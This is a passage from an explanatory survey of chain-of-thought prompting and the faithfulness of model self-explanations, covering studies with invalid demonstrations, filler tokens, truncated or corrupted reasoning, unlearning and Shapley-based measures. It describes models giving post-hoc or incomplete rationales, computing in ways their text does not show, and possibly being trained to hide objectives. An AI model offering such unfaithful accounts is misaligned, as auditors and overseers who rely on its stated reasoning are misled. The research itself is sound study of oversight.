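Text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the demonstrations, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. The paper's figure of over 80% of performance preserved with invalid demonstrations comes from dividing 39.5 by 48.5. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, about 73% of the improvement remained, which is still surprisingly large. When the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid reasoning, the steps it wrote were almost always sound, so it was not imitating the demonstrations' mistakes.

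Other changes did more harm. Shuffling both the numbers and the wording, so that steps appeared out of order, reduced accuracy to 23.1%. Using demonstrations that contained reasoning about an unrelated problem with unrelated numbers reduced it to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning at all. In 15 of 20 outputs from this last condition that Wang and colleagues read, the model had written irrelevant reasoning of its own, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. So the model copied from the demonstrations whether to stay on the question and how to order its steps, but supplied the logic from its training.

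This resembles what Min and colleagues found with random labels, and the same caution applies. A model that did not need valid reasoning in the prompt for school math might still be able to use it for something unfamiliar. Critics also objected that the tasks were few and fairly easy. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested invalid demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people did. Averaged over the tasks, demonstrations with invalid reasoning scored slightly below those with valid reasoning and above those with answers only.

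They also found that the published demonstrations for at least three of these tasks already contained unnoticed mistakes. One replaced −41 with −61 halfway through, then gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123, which is actually the product of −41 and −3.

Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that "completely illogical" reasoning does little harm is too strong for the prompts they used. Their invalid demonstration for evaluating logical expressions drops a "not" on the grounds that "English does not permit multiple negatives". But it also gives the correct order of operations at the start and correctly evaluates "not True" at the end, so a model could still learn a good deal from it. They tested only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and results varied widely between tasks.

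### Explanations from different sources

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations written by people, by the model under test, and by an outside model. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks. Each prompt had six demonstrations, all questions that the model had previously got wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

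| Task | Demonstrations without explanations | Step-by-step instruction, no demonstrations | Model's own explanations | Human explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations | o3-mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
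| Logical expressions | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Explanations helped a great deal with sarcasm and logical expressions but made little difference on commonsense questions. On sentence pairs, o3-mini's explanations lowered the score by almost 12 points. On school math, no set of demonstrations with explanations did as well as the plain instruction to think step by step.

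Part of the benefit probably came from the model writing out its reasoning rather than from the demonstrated explanations. Prompts with explanations also told the model to write its own. Compared with demonstrations without explanations, the step-by-step instruction alone achieved about 70% of the best improvement on sarcasm and 55% on logical expressions.

The model had answered every demonstrated question wrong, so Dhaini and colleagues had it write a new explanation for each correct answer. Its "own explanations" therefore don't explain the answers it originally chose. The team also ranked these explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness, which disagreed about half the time. Demonstrations with the highest-ranked explanations improved accuracy by only about one point over a random selection. Those with the lowest-ranked explanations lowered it by about four points, but on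 the second measure that drop comes entirely from school math, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five tasks, the lowest-ranked explanations did almost three points better than random ones on average. These results are weak evidence that faithful explanations make better demonstrations.

The team then paired demonstrations with the wrong explanations. Swapping explanations within a benchmark reduced accuracy by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on their source, and using explanations from a different benchmark reduced it by 7.5. The baseline was matching explanations that had ranked high on faithfulness, so these figures do not show whether a misplaced explanation is worse than none. The published averages allow a rough estimate. With swapped explanations from o3-mini, accuracy on sarcasm was about 75%, well above the 58.7% with no explanations and equal to the result with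 the step-by-step instruction. With swapped human explanations, accuracy on sentence pairs was about 66%, below the 72.4% with no explanations.

The content of the explanations matters, and more on some tasks than others. On the sarcasm task, much of the benefit remained even when the explanations belonged to other examples, as one would expect if they helped mainly by getting the model to write something before answering. On sentence pairs, mismatched explanations seem to mislead the model.

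### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse when they reasoned before answering. The researchers gave 16 models nearly 8,600 problems from nine datasets in which a hidden rule connects inputs to outputs. The rule might transform a grid of symbols, change a list of numbers or translate commands into an invented language. The demonstrations were input-output pairs with no reasoning. Answering directly beat reasoning first by 5.1 percentage points on average, or about 20% in relative terms. Its lead was largest on symbolic puzzles, and it grew with the number of demonstrations on the two datasets where the researchers varied that number.

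Zheng and colleagues propose that one cause is the distance a rationale puts between the demonstrations and the answer, which may make it harder for the model to continue the demonstrated pattern. To test this without any reasoning, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. When they placed the models' real rationales before the demonstrations instead, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below direct answering. On two datasets, real rationales lowered accuracy more than filler did, even when the filler was longer. Something in the rationales therefore lowered accuracy too, apart from the distance they added.

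The other cause is that the models were poor at stating the rule. The researchers tested separately whether models could state the rule from the demonstrations and whether they could apply it once told, and found that stating it was harder. A model that answers directly can skip this step because it only has to produce an output that fits the pattern. For simple labels, the lookup that Gao and Gao traced does this by copying the label of matching demonstrations. A model that reasons first may write down a wrong rule, which then becomes part of the input for every later token.

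Models sometimes reached the right answer after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented-language tasks, models that reasoned first got 16.7% of the answers right, but they both stated and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues infer that the answer depends partly on the written rule and partly on the same unwritten process as direct answering. Among the right answers, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering would have succeeded were 3.6 times as common as cases where the rule was right but direct answering would have failed. On a task with lists of numbers, they were 7.5 times as common.

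This suggests that the unwritten process produced those answers, but does not show it. A wrong rule can give the right output for a particular input. For example, "reverse the list" and "sort from high to low" both turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. A model that succeeds when it answers directly may also use a different computation when it reasons first. Still, such coincidences would have to be common to account for the whole gap on MiniSCAN, and if they were not, many of the stated rules did not produce the answers.

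The reasoning models in the study did better than ordinary models that reasoned before answering. But on three datasets the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 26.8%, slightly below the 28.4% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored by answering directly. The reasoning models also used about 40 times as many output tokens. They date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning models have improved greatly since, so these scores don't show whether current models have the same weakness.

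### Why accuracy is not evidence of a true account

Prompting for a rationale can raise accuracy for several reasons. The model might use the intermediate results it has written, in which case the rationale describes at least part of the process. The demonstrations or the instruction might help directly, as the explanations in Ye and Durrett's predict-then-explain prompts did. Or the extra text might keep the model's output relevant to the question, as demonstrations with relevant but invalid reasoning seem to do. Overall accuracy could rise by the same amount in each case.

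The improvement is also an average over many questions, so it is little evidence of whether the steps helped with any particular one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, text-davinci-002 got 15.4% of problems right without writing steps and 48.5% with them. Up to a third of its correct answers with steps may therefore be to problems it would have solved anyway, and the steps for those could be a post-hoc rationale. In Dhaini and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on commonsense questions was about 79% with or without explanations, so nearly all the correct answers could be of this kind.

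Sound reasoning in a rationale does not show that the model used it to reach its answer, either. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales that LaMDA wrote before giving right answers to school math problems, and found the logic correct in all but two. We would expect this result if the model worked from its written steps, but also if its grasp of the problem produced good steps and a good answer independently. Wei and colleagues wrote that the chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and left open what the model actually computes.

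An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. If a model writes down a wrong rule, applies it exactly and gets the wrong answer, its written steps accurately describe how it reached that answer. To find out whether a model used its written steps, researchers have to change the steps while keeping the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

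## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Changing the written steps shows whether the answer depends on them, but an answer can depend on steps that misrepresent how the model reached it, and an accurate explanation can come too late to affect the answer. Most tests of self-explanations therefore start from this broader definition, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) helped to establish. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

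Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer doesn't work either, since a faithful explanation of a mistake has to reflect the faulty reasoning behind it. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights didn't show how the model made its predictions.

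### Three cases

Some invented cases help to separate faithfulness from the properties that people confuse with it.

- **The review.** A model reads "Never a dull moment", labels it negative, and then writes that it did so because of the word "dull". Suppose this is exactly what happened.
- **The loan.** A model adds up points against an applicant and rejects anyone with 6 or more. A low income counts for 3 points, a short credit history for 2 and the applicant's zip code for 2, which makes 7. Before deciding, the model writes that the income is low and the credit history short. It takes those two factors from its written account and the zip code directly from the application.
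- **The proof.** A model has to say whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It saw this question so often in training that its hidden states settle on "yes" before it writes anything. It then writes a valid proof, (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), followed by "yes". With nonsense in place of the proof, it would still answer "yes".

| Property | Question | Review | Loan | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
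| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince readers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness | Are the stated reasons true of the subject? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Do they point to the answer given? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Do they cover everything that influenced the answer? | Yes | No | No |
| Causal dependence | Would changing the text change the answer? | No | Yes | No |
| Simulatability | Do they help an observer predict other answers? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
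| Faithfulness | Do they describe the process accurately? | Yes | Partly | No |

The account of the review is faithful even though the answer is wrong and the reason is bad. The account also came after the answer, so an explanation can be faithful without affecting the answer, as long as it describes something that did.

In the loan case, the written account does affect the decision. If someone deletes the credit history from it, the total falls to 5 and the model approves the loan. But the zip code was just as decisive, since the total without it is also 5. A reader of the account would expect the model to reject an otherwise identical applicant from another area, but the model would approve the loan.

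The proof played no part in the model's answer, but it is a good guide to the model's answers about other pairs of odd numbers, as long as those answers are correct. It is faultless as a justification, and unfaithful only if someone takes it as an account of how the model produced "yes".

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard for chains of thought, requiring that the prompt influence the answer only through the written reasoning, and that this reasoning determine the answer and play a causal role in producing it. The loan explanation fails this standard because the zip code affects the answer without going through the text. An explanation could meet the standard and still mislead. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads a model to write a bad argument for option (c), and the argument then leads it to answer (c). All of the hint's influence passes through the text,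 but the text never mentions the hint.

### How well people explain themselves

People also give fluent reasons for choices that had other causes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

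In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon". This raised the rate at which they later gave certain answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

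Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves using general ideas about what causes what, so their reports are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which students read an excerpt from a novel, some with a particular passage removed. The passage had no detectable effect on the excerpt's emotional impact. Yet students who had read it said that it increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. The first group's reports were therefore no more accurate than the second group's guesses.

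Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, so these experiments do not show how often people are wrong in daily life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes what the errors were about, arguing that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings one by one and settling on the last pair, without knowing that the order had swayed their choice. Similarly, the lending model might correctly describe adding up points without naming the factor that pushed the total over the limit.

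If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a true report can also come from a good guess. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires only accuracy, so a correct guess would count as faithful. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every behavioral test even if the computation behind its explanation never drew on what caused its answer. We should expect such explanations to be accurate about obvious influences but to miss strange ones, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

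### Why a chain of thought might not explain an answer

The best-known case against relying on written reasoning comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a decision in the sense that matters for auditing and safety, an account must be faithful.
2. A transformer computes in parallel. Many components contribute at once, and there are often several routes to the same answer.
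3. A chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, and the model selects what goes into it.
4. The text will therefore tend to leave out things that mattered, so nobody can assume that it explains the answer without checking.

Some researchers reject the first premise, arguing that a doctor can check a diagnosis against textbook reasoning even if the model reached it by matching similar cases from its training. Barez and colleagues reply that such an explanation could invite too much trust and hide systematic errors. Others object that we don't hold people to this standard. Barez and colleagues answer that training can teach models to hide their objectives, and that we can inspect a model's activations in ways that we may not inspect a person's thoughts. The premise holds for questions about causes, though not necessarily for every use of an explanation.

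They illustrate the second premise with 24 ÷ 3. The written steps might describe long division while different attention heads simultaneously retrieve the answer as a stored fact, match it to the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division. They acknowledge that the evidence for this parallel processing comes mainly from smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest. Barez and colleagues write that a single narrative "can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways". But a text can list any number of simultaneous influences, just as a bank's letter can list three reasons for refusing a loan. The difficulty is that the model may list the wrong ones, depending on its training and on what it can detect about its own computation. The computation behind a long chain of thought is also partly sequential, because each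 forward pass takes in the tokens that earlier passes produced. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on hard tasks the written steps are a necessary part of the computation, and accept that faithfulness may vary by task.

Their conclusion holds despite these objections because it requires only that nothing guarantees a faithful account, and ordinary training doesn't provide that guarantee. The architecture alone doesn't show that chains of thought are usually unfaithful. Experiments are needed to test that.

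Causal dependence is also harder to interpret when a model has several routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues call a step causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model writes that 12 × 12 = 144 and also recalls that √144 = 12, and either would have been enough. Changing the written step would not change the answer, but the step may still have contributed to it.

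Their full definition lists four properties: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness (valid reasoning). They say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four properties jointly necessary. The first statement must be right, because otherwise no account of a model's bad reasoning could be faithful.

### How many papers rely on it

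Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers treat chain of thought as showing how a model reaches its answers. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts, and had GPT-4o sort excerpts from them into five levels. In 217 papers (21.7%), a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. Another 15.2% presented it as an explanation without relying on its faithfulness. The share that relied on faithfulness was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and similar in law and finance (3 of 13).

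The overall figure is probably too high. An annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed about ten that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels. A random hundred should contain about 22 such papers, so the annotator rejected nearly half of them. Unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that belonged in those levels, the true share is closer to one in eight, which is still a lot of research that relies on an often untested assumption. The figure also depends on how papers are counted. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Barez and colleagues reported 244 papers out of 1,000, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

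### What an explanation may leave out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that critics have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Turning a distributed computation into readable text requires compression, and a summary can leave out a great deal without being false. They support this with experiments in which models that had not mentioned a hint sometimes mentioned it when sampled again. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that every interpretation is an approximation and so loses information. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and recommended asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

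Barez and colleagues accept part of this. In their view, a chain of thought can omit some internal computations, but it must be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simpler model of the computation whose parts correspond to internal states, so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding states. Suppose the explanation for the keystroke problem includes a count of 401 three-digit numbers. Some internal state should then hold that count, and changing it to 400 should lower the total from 1,392 to 1,389. The explanation can leave out which of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state encode the count.

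So both sides allow omissions but disagree about which ones matter. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, though they note that such an explanation may still omit a hint. The loan case shows why this test is too weak. Anyone told only about the low income and short credit history would correctly predict a rejection without learning that the zip code was decisive.

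A better requirement is that the reader also be right about which changes would have reversed the decision. Suppose the zip code counted for only 1 point and the limit was 5. The two stated factors would then be enough for a rejection, and removing either one would lead to approval whatever the zip code. Leaving out the zip code would be a reasonable simplification for this applicant. In the original case, the same omission hides a change that would have got the loan approved. If the explanation also said that the two stated factors were the only reasons, it would be false as well as incomplete.

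The right level of description therefore depends on the question. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts on the form could have changed the outcome, not the attention weights. Someone checking a calculation needs the intermediate results. At either level, the stated factors or steps must correspond to something that made a difference inside the model, and the proof does not meet this condition.

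### Whether behavior can reveal faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness change a model's input or its written reasoning and look at what it then writes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. Faithfulness concerns how the explanation relates to the model's internal process, which the tests never examine. A model could produce its answers and explanations through quite different processes and still be consistent. A pass is also provisional, because an edit nobody has tried might expose a contradiction.

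Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They described this assumption without defending it, and it is false, because two programs can sort lists by different methods and always produce the same result.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use self-consistency as their measure because they consider the true process inaccessible. In one example, Llama 2 70B answered that a candidate with a biology degree was not a good fit for a senior software job. When prompted for a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new session, it answered that the candidate was a good fit, so Madsen and colleagues count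 the explanation as faithful. The check confirms that the edit reverses the decision, but it doesn't show that the biology degree was the original problem, because a computer science degree might have made up for some other weakness, such as too little experience.

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument casts more doubt on passed faithfulness tests than on failed ones. If changing only the zip code reverses a model's decision, an explanation that the zip code played no part is false, and we can know this without looking inside the model. *Position* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness tests for chains of thought as self-consistency tests, and proposes training models to do well on them. Such training could make explanations more accurate, or it could only make models contradict themselves less.

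Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2's answer rarely changed after an edit, so it scored about 100% on tests where an unchanged answer counts as faithful and about 0% on tests where a changed answer does. Parcalabescu and Frank take this disagreement as support for their view, but tests of different properties would disagree even if each worked perfectly. The loan account, for example, would pass a test of dependence and fail a test for omitted factors.

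Their own measure, CC-SHAP, looks at which parts of the input matter for the answer and whether the same parts matter for the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. The Shapley value of input token j is

φⱼ = Σ w(S) [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)],

where S runs over sets of the other input tokens, val(S) is the model's output (such as the probability of a word) when it can see only S, and w(S) is a weight that makes the sum an average. In practice, they estimate this from a random sample of sets. They then divide each φⱼ by the sum of the absolute values of all of them, which gives each token's share of the total influence. For an explanation, they average these shares over all its tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation. It is 1 if they match exactly and −1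 if they are exact opposites. In their experiments, the averages for each model and task all fell between −0.4 and 0.4.

This brings the measurement closer to the model's processing, but Parcalabescu and Frank say plainly that it still measures self-consistency. The loan case shows what it can miss. Treat each of the three factors as one token, and the points total as the output. The contributions to the decision are then 3, 2 and 2. If the explanation draws on income and credit history in the same proportion and ignores the zip code, its contributions are 3, 2 and 0, and the score is

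(3×3 + 2×2 + 2×0) / (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.87.

This is a high score for an explanation that omits a decisive factor. The score could even be 1. If the zip code influenced the explanation's wording as much as it influenced the decision, the two sets of contributions would match even if the explanation never mentioned the zip code.

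## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether answers depend on the chain of thought by editing its text in four ways. The edits target different ways the text could fail to describe how the model got its answer.

### Four edits to one chain of thought

One of their problems concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and chose (D).

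In the simplest edit, the researchers delete everything in the chain after a given sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the model still picks (D) after one sentence, or with no chain at all, it did not need to write out the calculation, which may be a post-hoc rationale.

Another edit inserts a mistake into the reasoning. In one example, a second model rewrote a sentence to say that 20% of TV owners, instead of 24%, had four or more. The tested model continued from there, calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, and chose (C), 4.67%. Its answer changed from (D), 7.2%, so it was not ignoring the text. Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of a model choosing the option nearest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. A model that chose the nearest option would have answered (D) again, and the test would have shown no effect even though the model had followed the mistake.

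The wording of a chain could also carry information that a human reader would not notice, for example in the punctuation. To check for this, another model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model continues from the new version. The end of the chain is not reworded because it usually states the answer.

Finally, the researchers replace the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. Extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, whatever their content. If dots alone raised accuracy, some of the benefit of a chain of thought could come from computation that its words do not describe.

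| Edit | Failure it can rule out | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short, or insert a mistake | The answer was settled before the text | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase the chain | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy stays the same |
| Replace the chain with filler | The benefit comes from extra computation alone | Accuracy does not rise |

### Results by task

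Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the science questions of ARC (Easy).

The area over a curve summarizes the effect of cutting the chain at different points. The curve plots how often the answer matches the full-chain answer against the fraction of the chain the model sees, from 0 to 1. The area above the curve is the share of answers that differ, averaged over the cutting points. For example, if 60% of answers differ with no chain and this share falls in a straight line to zero with the full chain, the area is a triangle of ½ × 0.6 = 0.30. AQuA scored higher, at 0.44, because matches remained rare until the last two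 sentences of the chain. ARC (Easy) scored 0.02.

| Task | Area, chain cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
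| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

A chain can affect answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, chains raised accuracy by only one point, yet both areas were second only to AQuA's. The chains must have made almost as many right answers wrong as they corrected.

These are averages over many questions, and the tests are much less reliable for a single chain. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared the test results with its own labels of which chains were faithful, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On logic questions, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for inserting mistakes and from −0.15 to 0.13 for cutting the chain short, depending on the model. Errors in the labels could explain some of the disagreement.

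### Filler and shortened chains in newer models

Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy in the 2023 experiment, and filler did not raise it. Later experiments found that filler does help some models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 competition math problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped several open models, but only if it came after the question. This is expected, because positions before the question cannot attend to it.

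So some models can do useful work that the text does not show. The gain is small compared with that from written reasoning, which let Opus 4.5 solve about 91% of the same problems. Many other models gained nothing from filler. On a set of arithmetic problems, filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that lists of animals or colors reduced one Qwen3 model's accuracy at multiplication to almost zero. Therefore, if accuracy falls when dots replace a chain of thought, the dots themselves may be partly responsible.

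*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also shortened the much longer chains of reasoning models. Nearly half of the problems that a model had solved with its full chain were still solved with only the first quarter. This doesn't show that the rest of the chain was post-hoc, since the model may have finished the calculation early and then checked it, and more than half of the problems were no longer solved after the cut. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that, among responses that ended in a wrong answer, only 1–3% from ordinary models and 12.4% from a reasoning model were locked into that answer from the start.

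### Model size and the same-answer measure

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler test that only compares a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Their models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks. On six tasks it changed its answer more often than every other size, including the smaller models, which gained little from writing steps. The researchers conclude that reasoning becomes less faithful on most tasks as models get larger and more capable.

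Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, checked this on three families of open models. They write the measure as

U = (1/n) Σ 1[a₀(x) = a₁(x)],

where n is the number of questions, a₀(x) is the answer to question x without a chain, and a₁(x) is the answer with one. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so a high U supposedly indicates unfaithful reasoning. U rose with size in Llama 2, as the earlier result would suggest. In the Pythia family it was lowest at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. But the small Pythia models were mostly guessing, and they favored particular letters. A model that always answers (A) gets the worst possible U, whatever its chains contain.

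To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options the second time. They then divided U by N, the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter both times. With four options, the model that always answers (A) has U = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that always answers correctly, with or without a chain, also has U = 1, but the right answer keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so N is ¼ and the model scores 4. Because N is never more than 1, the correction cannot lower any score. It lowers small models' scores only relative to those of capable models. The correction flattened most of the Pythia curve, but Llama 2's scores still rose with size.

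The corrected score tracked accuracy closely. A linear fit explains 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the measure, because a model's reasoning should not count as less faithful just because the model is more often right. But part of the correlation comes from the correction itself, since dividing by N raises the scores of accurate models most.

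A similar problem exists without the correction. If two answers to a question differ, at least one is wrong. On ARC (Easy), the 175-billion-parameter model was wrong on about 4% of questions both with and without a chain, so its answers could differ on at most about 8%. The measured dependence was therefore bound to be low, however the model reached its answers.

### Unlearning a step

A model that does not need to write its steps might still carry them out internally, using knowledge in its weights. Bentham and colleagues suggested testing this by editing the weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, ran a test of this kind:

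1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain of thought and again without one. The researchers keep only questions on which the two answers agree.
2. For each sentence in the chain, they train a separate copy of the model to find that sentence less probable. They target only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the copy does not lose the ability to write reasoning.
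3. Each altered copy answers the question directly, with no chain.
4. If any copy gives a different answer, the chain counts as faithful.

The same-answer measure would count every chain that passes the first step as unfaithful. Yet unlearning a sentence changed the answer for 22–71% of these chains, across four models with at most 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake did. For Llama-3-8B on ARC (Challenge), unlearning changed about 40% of answers and inserting a mistake changed about 16%.

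To check for side effects, the researchers gave the altered copies 20 other questions from the same set, and 95–99.5% of the answers stayed the same. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Tutek and colleagues regard their percentages as a lower bound, because a model with two routes to an answer can lose one and still reach the answer by the other. But the percentages could also be too high. A chain has about five sentences, each unlearned in a separate round, and it passes if any round changes the answer. If each round altered 2% of answers by accident, five rounds would alter almost 10%. Some sentences also state the answer, and training a model against such a sentence could make that answer less likely even if the model didn't use the sentence to reach it.

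In a study of 100 examples, a sentence's effect on the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with people's ratings of how well the sentence supported that answer.

### Confidence after a corrupted step

Most of these tests register an effect only if the answer changes, although a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure that loss of confidence. Let m be the model's score for the right answer's token, before the softmax, minus the score of the strongest rival. Their measure, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is

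NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

If corrupting a step reduces the margin m from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the margin stays the same, NLDD is 0, and if it grows, NLDD is negative. The paper also divides each margin by a model-specific constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task, keeping only problems the model solved with the clean chain. PrOntoQA problems require deductions about invented creatures, such as "all zumpus are impus".

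| Model | NLDD, school math (GSM8K) | NLDD, deduction (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Despite these differences, all three models had near-perfect accuracy on both tasks. The NLDD scores are hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues deleted every step after the one they corrupted, so a high score may reflect the missing steps more than the mistake. This is especially a problem in school math, where the last step usually produces the final number.

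They call Gemma's result on PrOntoQA "anti-faithful" and interpret it as post-hoc rationalization. But if the chain had no effect on the answer, NLDD would be close to zero. A value of −52.5 means that corrupting and cutting the chain increased the margin by about half. The chain did affect the model, but it made the right answer less secure.

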